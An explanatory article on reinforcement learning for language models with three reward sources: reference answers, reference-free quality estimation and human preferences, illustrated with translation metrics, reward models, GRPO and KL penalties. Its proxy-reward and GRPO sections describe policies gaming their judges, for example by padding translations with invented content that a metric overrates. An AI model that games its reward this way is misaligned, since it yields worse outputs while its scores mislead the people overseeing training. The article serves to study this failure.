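# Training on estimated quality: reinforcement learning without reference outputs, compared with ground truth and human preferences

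## What are the three sources of training signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores. The model produces an output, a judge (a program, another model or a person) scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The score can come from three sources. The first is comparison with a known correct answer. The second is an estimate based only on the input and output, which machine translation researchers call quality estimation. The third is people, who rate outputs or choose between them.

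Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, state the goal as the highest possible expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here x is an input from a collection D, such as a sentence to translate or a maths problem, and y is an output. The policy π is the model being trained. For each input, it assigns a probability to every possible output. A language model does this by assigning a probability to each next word or word-piece, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. The reward r is a single number for the pair of x and y. The expectation is an average over inputs and over outputs sampled from the policy, so the judge must be able to score text that nobody wrote or checked in advance.

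Textbook reinforcement learning looks rather different. An agent balancing a pole takes many small steps, and the reward belongs to the environment. With language models, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, one prompt and one completion usually make up a whole episode, the score covers the entire completion, and the designer replaces the environment's reward with one of their own making. (In practice designers also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.)

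A reference is a text that counts as correct for a given input, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses the word this way. Engineers also call the starting model the "reference model", but that use is unrelated. The three signals differ in what the judge receives. A ground-truth judge takes the input x, the output y and a reference y*, or runs y through a fixed correctness check. A quality-estimation judge takes only x and y. Human feedback is a person's verdict on y given x, and developers usually train a reward model on many such verdicts, producing a judge that predicts which outputs people would favour.

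### One sentence under three judges

Suppose the policy has to translate "Der Arzt hat ihr von der Reise abgeraten" and samples two candidates, "The doctor advised her about the trip" and "The doctor recommended that she not travel". The first candidate reads well but gets the meaning wrong, because the German verb *abraten* means to advise against something. The second conveys that meaning correctly, though its wording is free.

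For ground-truth supervision, a translator has supplied the reference "The doctor advised her against the trip", and the judge compares each candidate with it. The score depends heavily on the method of comparison, so it can be wrong even when the reference is correct. A judge that counts shared words finds six of the reference's seven words in the wrong translation and two in the right one. Older translation metrics such as BLEU and ChrF measure overlap of this general kind, BLEU with words and ChrF with characters. A judge that compared meanings would rank the right translation higher.

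A quality-estimation judge receives the German sentence and one candidate translation. *QE-EBM* (2024) defines the task as scoring a source and its translation without a gold reference. The judge must therefore be able to tell *abraten* ("advise against") from ordinary advice, because if it relies on fluency, it will pass both candidates.

A bilingual reader would pick the second candidate in a few seconds. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers for this kind of choice, the best of four outputs, because people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores. But the judgment covers only the candidates shown. If the policy writes a third translation after the next update, either a person or a reward model has to score it.

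### What a new training input costs, and which tasks each signal reaches

Ground truth requires a reference for every new input. Ito and colleagues note that references are expensive, that many tasks need several because the same information can be phrased well in many ways, and that poor references lead to poor evaluation. Mathematics mostly avoids these problems because a final answer is short and can be written in only a few ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese open-weight model, describes the usual method, in which the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule checks it. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases check the answer. This is why training on such checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often focuses on mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes.

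Quality estimation requires only inputs, so any German text can be used to train a German–English system. The effort goes into building the judge beforehand. This is easier in translation, where researchers compile human ratings every year for a shared evaluation task. Ito and colleagues credit those ratings for the field's frequent use of learned estimators. In principle the method works for any task with a competent judge, but building one can be hard. A translation or a summary should contain what its source contains, so a judge can check it against the source. A story has to contain things that its prompt does not, and comparing it with the prompt reveals little about whether those additions are any good. For open-ended tasks, developers have recently turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the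 training signal then depends strongly on the quality of the model doing the checking.

Direct human feedback requires a person to judge every new output, which is impractical for most training runs. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million input–output pairs but collected only about 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation (one for every 33 training pairs) and 5,000 for matching a writing style (one for every 400). The reward model scored the rest. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, followed the same pattern. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to build the reward model, which then scored outputs during reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Although it takes more labour, human feedback can be used for tasks that have no answer key and no existing judge, provided people can recognise a good output when they read one.

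### Why human feedback and quality estimation get confused

Once trained, the reward model scores an output given its input, without needing a reference or a person. A quality-estimation model does the same, and many of these models were also trained on human judgments. *QE-EBM* describes the widely used COMET-Kiwi as a multilingual text encoder with a prediction head fitted to human ratings of translations.

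"Quality estimation" describes what the judge receives and "human feedback" describes where its knowledge came from, so a reward model trained on preferences falls under both. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists its preference-trained reward model as a reward without a reference answer, and adds that this kind of reward can handle a broader range of queries. Other quality estimators are not trained on human preferences. Ito and colleagues describe some that learn to imitate the scores of a reference-based metric, and some that learn to tell a human text from a deliberately damaged copy.

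Titles in the translation literature do not reliably show where the training signal came from. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a quality-estimation model as the reward, so the human feedback consists of ratings previously used to train that model. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023), whose subtitle includes "Human Feedback", reports some runs with COMET-QE as the reward and others with BLEU, which involves no human judgment of any output. When a paper credits human feedback with an improvement, readers may need to check whether anyone judged the trained model's own outputs. Ziegler and colleagues did collect new labels during some runs, using fresh samples from the changing policy. A fixed estimator trained on ratings of older systems cannot provide new human judgments of the current policy's outputs.

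Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics address the same problem in different terms, and finds that citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total. He also tested the 2022 version of COMET-Kiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on the hard translation items of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. From English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. Into English, it was right only 59% of the time from both Chinese and German, compared with 77% and 71% for GPT-4o. These results support his point that the metric belongs in the comparison, but they don't show that specialised estimators are better judges in general.

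### Mixed cases

Some judges are language models that receive the reference answer. The Qwen team prompts one of its older models with the question, the response and a reference answer, so that correct responses in an unexpected format still earn their reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) tests two versions of this method. One turns the judge's verdict into a reward of 0 or 1, and the other uses the probability of the first token of the judge's output as the reward. Both count as ground truth because the judge receives a reference, but the judge is still a learned model and can be wrong about whether the response matches. DeepSeek-V3's learned reward model only partly fits this category, because it checks free-form answers against the expected answer where there is one but judges creative writing from the question and the response alone.

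Running a program can produce a graded score even when nobody knows the best answer. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities may be infeasible, but measuring a proposed tour is easy. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (June 2026), Lin, Gao and colleagues trained models on twelve programming-contest tasks of this kind with a method they call RiVER. For each task, the model writes sixteen programs. An evaluator runs them all on the same ten hidden test instances, rejects those that crash, exceed the time limit or break the rules, and measures the results of the others. On each instance, the best program receives 1, invalid programs receive −1, and the rest receive between −0.5 and 0.5 according to rank. Each program's training score is its average over the ten instances.

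Like quality estimation, RiVER uses no reference. But its evaluator measures the output, as a maths checker does, whereas a quality estimator predicts how good it is. Someone has to write an evaluator for a new task. The score also depends on the fifteen competing programs, so it is not a function of x and y alone. RiVER uses rankings because, with raw scores, an instance whose scores span thousands of points would outweigh one whose scores span tens, regardless of which better separates good programs from bad.

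The training raised Qwen3-8B's rating on contests of the same type from 845 to 987 and GLM-Z1-9B's from 805 to 962. Their accuracy on ordinary pass-or-fail coding benchmarks also rose, by an average of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. Lin and colleagues add that the gains from training on raw scores don't carry over to those benchmarks. Their figures support this for Qwen3-8B, which gained about 0.2 points when trained on raw scores with the standard algorithm, but less well for GLM-Z1-9B, which gained about 1.9.

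A single training run can also combine all three sources. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a run that added up five rewards. One was MetricX, a learned metric that can accept a reference but was used here without one, as a quality estimator. Another estimator was trained on professional translators' error annotations. A prompted language model penalised unnatural phrasing, and a general reward model covered wider abilities. Only the fifth reward, ChrF, used references, and these were machine translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 translations of each source text, and the team kept the one that MetricX, again without a reference, rated best. The ground-truth signal therefore also depended on quality estimation.

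### Proxy reward and true quality

The developers of a translation system want good translations, but none of these judges directly measures a translation's true quality. Training maximises the proxy reward, which is the number the judge returns. Lambert uses the term for the score of a preference-trained reward model, which he considers at best correlated with how useful the model turns out to be. The distinction also applies to ground truth, since Ito and colleagues describe similarity to a reference as a proxy for quality.

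The reward can be written as r(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y), where q is true quality and e is the judge's error. The policy can raise its average reward by producing better outputs or by producing outputs that the judge overrates, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. For example, the word-counting judge overrates "advised her about the trip". In translation, He et al. observed the result, known as over-optimisation: the reward kept rising while quality declined.

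Nobody can observe q, so experimenters approximate it with a measure not used in training, such as new human ratings, withheld answers or a stronger judge. In TranslateGemma, professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs. On MetricX, a close relative of one of the training rewards, the trained models improved in all 55 pairs tested. The translators found the largest trained model clearly better than the untrained one in seven of their ten pairs, level in two and worse in one, Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. The gap between the two measures was clearest in English to German, where the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19, while the translators' error score was 2.2 before training and 2.3 after. The two tests used different texts, and the training also included a supervised stage, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reward, but they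 do show that a proxy score can improve without a gain that professional translators notice.

Human ratings are also an approximation. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices among four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. They also called it "perilous" to have a model tested by the same workforce whose judgements had trained it. Their summarisation models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that reproduced the first three sentences of the text.

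## How can an output be scored without a reference?

Without a reference, developers have to build the standard of quality into the judge. They fit a model to human ratings or to human choices between outputs, prompt a general-purpose language model, or write rules. A single reward can combine several of these methods, as TranslateGemma's did.

### Regressors trained on human ratings

In machine translation, most ratings come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main formats. In direct assessment, raters, usually non-experts, score each translation from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error in the text and grade its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a perfect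 translation scores 0. Direct assessments are noisy but cover nearly 50 language pairs. MQM annotations are more reliable, but they are slow and expensive to produce, and WMT has them for only seven pairs.

In the translation "The doctor advised her about the trip", an annotator would probably mark one major error, worth 5 points. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, use a version of the score that accounts for length and in which higher is better:

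$$s = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of words in the translation. A seven-word translation with one major error has s = 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. "The doctor recommended that she not travel" would score 1, or 0.86 if the annotator counted its loose wording as a minor error.

A regressor is a model that learns to predict a number, such as a quality score. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from COMET, a metric that takes a source, a translation and a reference. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each text into a series of vectors, one per word-piece. A pooling layer merges these into one vector per text, and a small neural network computes a score from the merged vectors. The team then made a quality estimator, COMET-QE, by removing the reference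 and shrinking the network to fit the smaller input. COMET-QE predicts direct-assessment scores (*Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?*, 2024).

CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, introduced two years later, joins the source and the translation into one sequence before encoding them. The encoder can therefore relate "abgeraten" directly to "advised", whereas COMET-QE compares the two sentences only after compressing each into a single vector. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

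$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda_w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}$$

The first term compares the human score y with the predicted score ŷ. If the human score is 0.29, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.19 to the loss, and a prediction of 0.4 adds less than 0.01. The second term penalises the model for wrongly tagging individual words as good or bad, and some versions leave it out. The model was first trained on 657,000 direct assessments in 24 language pairs, with references included, and then adapted to use only sources and translations. Seeing references in the first stage helped, even though the final model scores translations without them.

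Google's MetricX uses much larger language models. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to minimize squared error, first on direct assessments and then mostly on MQM scores. For the first stage, they adjusted each rater's scores to make strict and lenient raters comparable. Some training examples included references and others didn't, so the same model can score outputs with or without one. MetricX-25 keeps this design but starts from Gemma 3, a newer 12-billion-parameter language model.

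Training with squared error pushes the predicted score for an output towards the average rating people gave to similar outputs. If nobody has rated similar outputs, the training data do little to determine the score.

### Reward models trained on choices

When people choose between outputs instead of rating them, there is no number for a regressor to copy. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that the probability of a person preferring output a to output b depends only on the difference between their scores:

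$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))}}$$

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output the person chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

Suppose a reward model gives "recommended that she not travel" a score of 1.6 and "advised her about the trip" a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers the first, correct translation is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77. If the reader does prefer it, the loss is 0.26, and training widens the gap between the scores. If the reader picks the other one, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order more than three times as hard as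 it would have widened the gap. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers picked the best of four outputs, used the same formula with four terms in the denominator.

Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 1.6 means only that the model ranks a translation above one with 0.4, not that the translation is good. A choice between two translations also doesn't show how much better the chosen one was. Human choices are biased too, and a reward model learns those biases.

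Rei, Stewart and colleagues found a related weakness in a ranking model trained on pairs of translations, with references available. The model ordered translations of the same sentence well, but it was worse than their regressors at comparing whole systems. Its training data contained only pairs whose human scores differed by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale, and Rei and colleagues suspect that it learned to separate clear cases but not to score close ones.

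### Prompted language models and rubrics

A general language model can judge outputs without any training on ratings. The developer describes the task in a prompt, supplies the input and the output, and asks for a score. Ito and colleagues list flexibility and the model's ability to give reasons for a score among the method's advantages. In translation, GEMBA-MQM shows GPT-4 a few annotated examples and asks it to list the errors in a new translation with their severities. When Geng and colleagues ran GEMBA-MQM on English–German data from WMT 2023, its ranking of translations agreed with the human ranking about as well as CometKiwi's. GEMBA-MQM was much worse at locating errors, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms) of 5.4 out of 100 for exact passages, against 23.5 for CometKiwi.

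For each criterion k in a rubric, the language model returns c_k, which is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The developer gives each criterion a weight w_k, and a common way to combine them is:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler might give 5 points for naming the fault, 3 for asking for a repair by a certain date, 1 for a polite tone and 1 for staying under 150 words. A short, polite letter that names the fault but gives no date scores 7/10, or 0.7. A long, curt letter with both the fault and the date scores 0.8. If the developer decides the date is less important and lowers its weight to 1, the scores become 7/8 (0.875) and 6/8 (0.75), so the short letter now ranks higher. Anything not on the list has no effect on the score, so a letter with the wrong address loses no points, and a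 policy can learn to exploit such gaps.

The wording of the criteria does not always matter much. Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed prompts made little difference to a language model's performance when judging, which implies that the model relied on a notion of quality it had already learned. He also notes that definitions of even a common criterion such as "hallucination rate" vary widely.

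### Rules and simple statistics

Rules are the scoring method that takes the least computation. A length check compares the word counts of the translation and the source and rejects extreme ratios. A language identifier rejects an output that is still in German. A word aligner links each source word to its likely counterpart, so a developer can count the source words that have no match. Early quality estimators in translation relied mainly on hand-built features like these, according to Geng and colleagues.

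These rules cannot distinguish between the two translations of the doctor's advice. Both are in English and have seven words, against eight in the German. An aligner would probably score the wrong one higher, because that translation follows the German almost word by word. Ito and colleagues describe the same limit in metrics that check whether the names and key terms of the source reappear in the output. A translation can include all of them and still reverse the meaning with a negation.

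Translating the output back into German would work better here. "The doctor advised her about the trip" might come back as "Der Arzt beriet sie über die Reise", which has a different verb from the original. But back-translation requires a second translation system, and the result depends on how good that system is. Developers who want a quick filter against broken outputs can use rules and leave finer distinctions to a learned judge.

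### How often the judges agree with people

Researchers test a judge on outputs that people have already rated. They often measure agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares the judge's ranking of the outputs with the human ranking and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The combination of six models that Rei, Treviso and colleagues submitted in 2022 had correlations ranging from 0.38 for English–Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian–English, so a judge's average is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular language pair. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reported improvements of up to 0.10 with larger models.

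Juraska, Domhan and colleagues compared versions of MetricX-25 trained with and without references. The table gives their results on human ratings from WMT 2024, as percentages. Segment-level scores measure how often the metric and the human raters agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or that the two are equal. System-level scores measure agreement on which of two translation systems is better overall, with partial credit for near misses. The last row uses ratings in a newer format, where expert raters mark errors and also give a score out of 100.

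| Test data | Segment, no reference | Segment, with reference | System, no reference | System, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 55.0 | 55.7 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| English–Spanish | 69.4 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 57.2 | 58.2 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Average of nine other pairs | 54.3 | 55.1 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

References add about a point at the segment level and up to two at the system level, except in English–Spanish. These gains are much smaller than the remaining room for improvement, both with and without references. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

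In 2025, WMT merged its separate competitions for metrics and quality estimation into one (WMT, 2025). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at comparing systems, but that the established reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments.

The segment-level result is more relevant to training, because reinforcement learning rewards each output separately. A system's score averages over many passages, which lets random errors cancel out but does not remove a systematic preference for some kind of mistake. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) explains that scoring more outputs with a metric reduces the variance of a comparison, but the comparison remains biased unless human ratings correct it.

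A metric can also agree with people without comparing the translation with its source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took good translations and gave the reference-based version of COMET either an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. For German–English, the wrong source lowered the average score only from 0.89 to 0.85, while the wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. Gain and colleagues conclude that quality estimation should be the primary way to judge faithfulness, since the source determines what a translation ought to mean. Their experiment supports the criticism of COMET better than it supports this remedy, because a quality estimator, which uses no reference, could still rely on fluency instead of the source.

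### Metrics and reward models as one technology

Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models are one technology because their developers face the same decisions about data, output format and testing, and because text-generation researchers were already using metrics as rewards in the 2010s. Those metrics mostly counted the words an output shared with a reference, and models learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem, and some, such as BLEURT, were published, then tested in a WMT evaluation, then used as rewards.

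Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed separately, from work on games and robotics. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation and does not evaluate its reward model. In his survey of citations from 2021 to 2025, which covered up to 300 papers per field per year, almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning.

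His experiments test what is lost through this separation. He added CometKiwi to a translation benchmark that had not included any translation metric. It beat GPT-4o on translation into Chinese but lost to it on translation into English. From English into German, CometKiwi scored 68%, against 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for Aya Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter multilingual model. In a second experiment, the task was to judge whether summaries were supported by their source articles. A metric trained on similar data reached a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, while none of the prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. Those two models agreed on 89% of the summaries, compared with 73% agreement between human raters, so they may share the same errors.

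The two experiments are small, and the summarisation metric had the advantage of being trained on data from the same collection, but they still give developers good reason to test an existing metric before training a new reward model. Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge completely. A metric usually measures one narrow aspect of quality using a public definition, whereas a reward model also has to reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. He also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

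### Why test accuracy does not make a judge safe to optimise

A test set contains outputs from existing systems. During training, the policy keeps changing in ways that raise its score, so it can start to produce kinds of output that are rare in the test set.

Suppose a judge is 99.9% accurate on an ordinary test, but gives the highest possible score to the remaining 1 in 1,000 outputs, which are bad. If we sample several outputs for one input and keep the one with the highest score, we keep a bad output 1.6% of the time with 16 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. Reinforcement learning increases this further, because each update also makes high-scoring outputs more common in the next round of samples.

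MetricX had a fault that the usual tests hardly detect. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues paired ordinary translations with deliberately bad ones and counted how often the metric gave the bad one a worse score. The 2023 version did so for only 58% of translations with a part missing and 38% of translations that repeated their entire text. A length check would catch many of these bad translations. A 2024 version trained only on human ratings ranked an empty output below a real translation 51% of the time, which is about chance level. When the team added artificial examples of such failures to the training data, this figure rose to 94%. Yet the metric's segment-level accuracy on ordinary WMT translations changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any language pair. These figures come from tests with references, but Juraska and colleagues report similar trends without them.

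A judge can become less accurate as the systems it scores improve, even on ordinary outputs. Rei, Stewart and colleagues cite a 2019 WMT finding that metrics agreed less with people when the comparison included only the best systems. A policy's outputs likewise become harder to score accurately as it improves during training.

Some translation systems generate many candidates and use quality estimation to select one. When WMT's organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics (Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues, 2025), they warned that it might favour these systems and said that the official ranking would use human evaluation instead.

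### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

Adding artificial bad outputs to the training data helps with failures that developers can anticipate. It can also make up for the shortage of MQM annotations, since a program can damage or regenerate translations and label the errors automatically. But these translations and labels may not resemble real ones, a problem known as distribution shift.

Geng and colleagues describe two earlier methods in which this happened. MQMQE removed random passages from human translations and filled the gaps with words to which a translation model assigned low probability, which made the text less fluent than real machine translation. InstructScore used GPT-4 to write translations with errors of a given severity. The results were fluent, but good translation systems rarely make such errors. On English–German data from WMT 2023, an estimator trained only on MQMQE's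 synthetic data reached a Spearman correlation of 0.24, and one trained only on InstructScore's reached 0.12. Further training on real MQM annotations raised these correlations to 0.38 and 0.35.

The paper's own method uses two translation models. The Generator translates a sentence while keeping close to a human reference, so that differences from the reference are more likely to be real errors than harmless synonyms. A separate Annotator then assigns a probability to each word that differs. A lower probability means a more severe error, and a word with a high enough probability counts as correct. Finally, an algorithm extends each error to the shortest complete phrase that contains it, because human annotators tend to mark phrases. Estimators trained only on these data reached 0.36 on the same test, and 0.43 after training on real annotations.

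Much of the improvement came from using a separate model to label the errors. When the Generator labelled its own translations, it marked 1.6% of the words as wrong, and the resulting estimator scored 0.26. An Annotator trained on four times as many sentence pairs marked 19.2%, and the estimator scored 0.36. With a separate Annotator trained on the same amount of data as the Generator, the estimator scored 0.30, so using a separate model accounted for 0.04 of the 0.10 gain.

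## How does a score change the model?

Some methods for optimising a judge's score use only the order of the scores, others also use the distances between them, and one requires access to the judge's internal workings.

Three COMET-QE scores from He and colleagues illustrate the differences. The source text is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. A correct English translation scored 2.84, a version with five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", scored 5.60, and a version in German scored 4.58. A higher score is supposed to mean a better translation, so COMET-QE ranked the only correct one last. Suppose a policy samples these three outputs.

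### Keeping the best output

The most direct method is to sample several outputs, keep the one with the highest score and train on it. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turns this best-of-n selection into a training loop. In each round, the policy generates n outputs for every input in a batch, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring output for each input becomes a training example. Ordinary fine-tuning then raises the probability of these outputs, as if people had written them, and the updated policy generates the outputs for the next round. In the experiments by He and colleagues, each round used 1,024 source sentences with eight candidates per sentence.

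RAFT keeps the padded one of the three whisky translations. The fine-tuning step uses neither the 5.60 score nor the other two outputs. But probabilities sum to one, so making the padded translation more likely leaves less probability for all other outputs, including the correct translation.

RAFT uses only the order of the judge's scores, so any scores that rank the candidates the same way produce the same update. This allowed He and colleagues to give a score of minus infinity to any translation that simple rules flagged as faulty, which guarantees that it loses to any unflagged candidate. A method that averages scores could not handle an infinite one. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which averages scores, instead gives translations in the wrong language −25, the worst value on MetricX's scale.

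Dong and colleagues suggest that ranking also makes RAFT less sensitive to noise in the reward, though it cannot correct for a judge that consistently overrates padded answers. A clearer advantage is that RAFT needs less memory, because generation, scoring and fine-tuning happen separately. It can load one model at a time, whereas the older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) typically keeps four in memory.

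### Policy gradients and the baseline

Policy-gradient methods learn from every sampled output, good or bad. They adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term ∇log π is the direction that makes output y more probable, and the score r determines how far to move in that direction. The formula uses r only as a number, so the score can come from any kind of judge.

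In this basic form, known as REINFORCE, all three whisky translations push their own probability up, because all three scores are positive. Over very many samples the outputs with higher scores win, but any single batch gives a noisy estimate. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from each score reduces the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

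Subtracting a baseline from the score does not change the average update. The expectation of ∇log π is the gradient of the sum of all output probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The update then makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

PPO learns its baseline with a value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train because the judge normally scores only the finished text. Using the average score of several outputs for the same input as the baseline takes less compute. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. RLOO is similar, but compares each output's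 score with the average of the others.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which uses the group average and also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The whisky translations have a mean score of 4.34 and a (population) standard deviation of 1.14.

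| Translation | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.84 | −1.50 | −1.32 |
| Padded with invented rules | 5.60 | +1.26 | +1.11 |
| German instead of English | 4.58 | +0.24 | +0.21 |

The update therefore lowers the probability of the correct translation and raises the probability of both faulty ones. RAFT would have lowered the probability of the correct translation only indirectly and would not have reinforced the German one.

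In its usual form, GRPO gives every word-piece in an output the same advantage. The padded translation begins with the full text of the correct one, so those opening words receive advantages of both +1.11 and −1.32, which nearly cancel if the two texts carry equal weight per word-piece. The remaining effect is mostly at the point where the correct translation stops and the padded one continues, and there the policy learns to keep writing.

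Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero. But the relative distances between scores do affect the advantages. If a rule detected the German translation and replaced its score with −25, the correct translation's advantage would rise from −1.32 to +0.60, although the padded translation's would still be higher, at +0.80.

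Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages to groups whose scores are close together. Scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 5, 1 and 1. If the gap of 0.01 is only noise in the judge's scores, GRPO still trains on it as strongly as on the gap of 4. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

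The full objective includes two safeguards against moving too far:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here ρ_k is the output's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once a well-scored output has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain until the policy draws a new batch. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each word-piece separately. It also makes only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The second safeguard is the KL penalty.

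These updates redistribute probability among outputs the policy already produces. After GRPO training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model solved more mathematics problems by majority vote over several attempts, but the share it solved at least once in those attempts did not rise. The team concluded that training had made existing correct answers more frequent without improving the model's underlying ability. Their evidence comes from one model on two benchmarks.

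### The KL penalty

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the starting policy π₀. The penalised objective is:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

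This amounts to replacing each score r with r − β log(π/π₀), so an output loses reward as the model becomes more likely to produce it than it was at the start of training. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the objective. RAFT can also use it by ranking outputs on the adjusted score.

If the policy could represent any distribution, the best solution would be:

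$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

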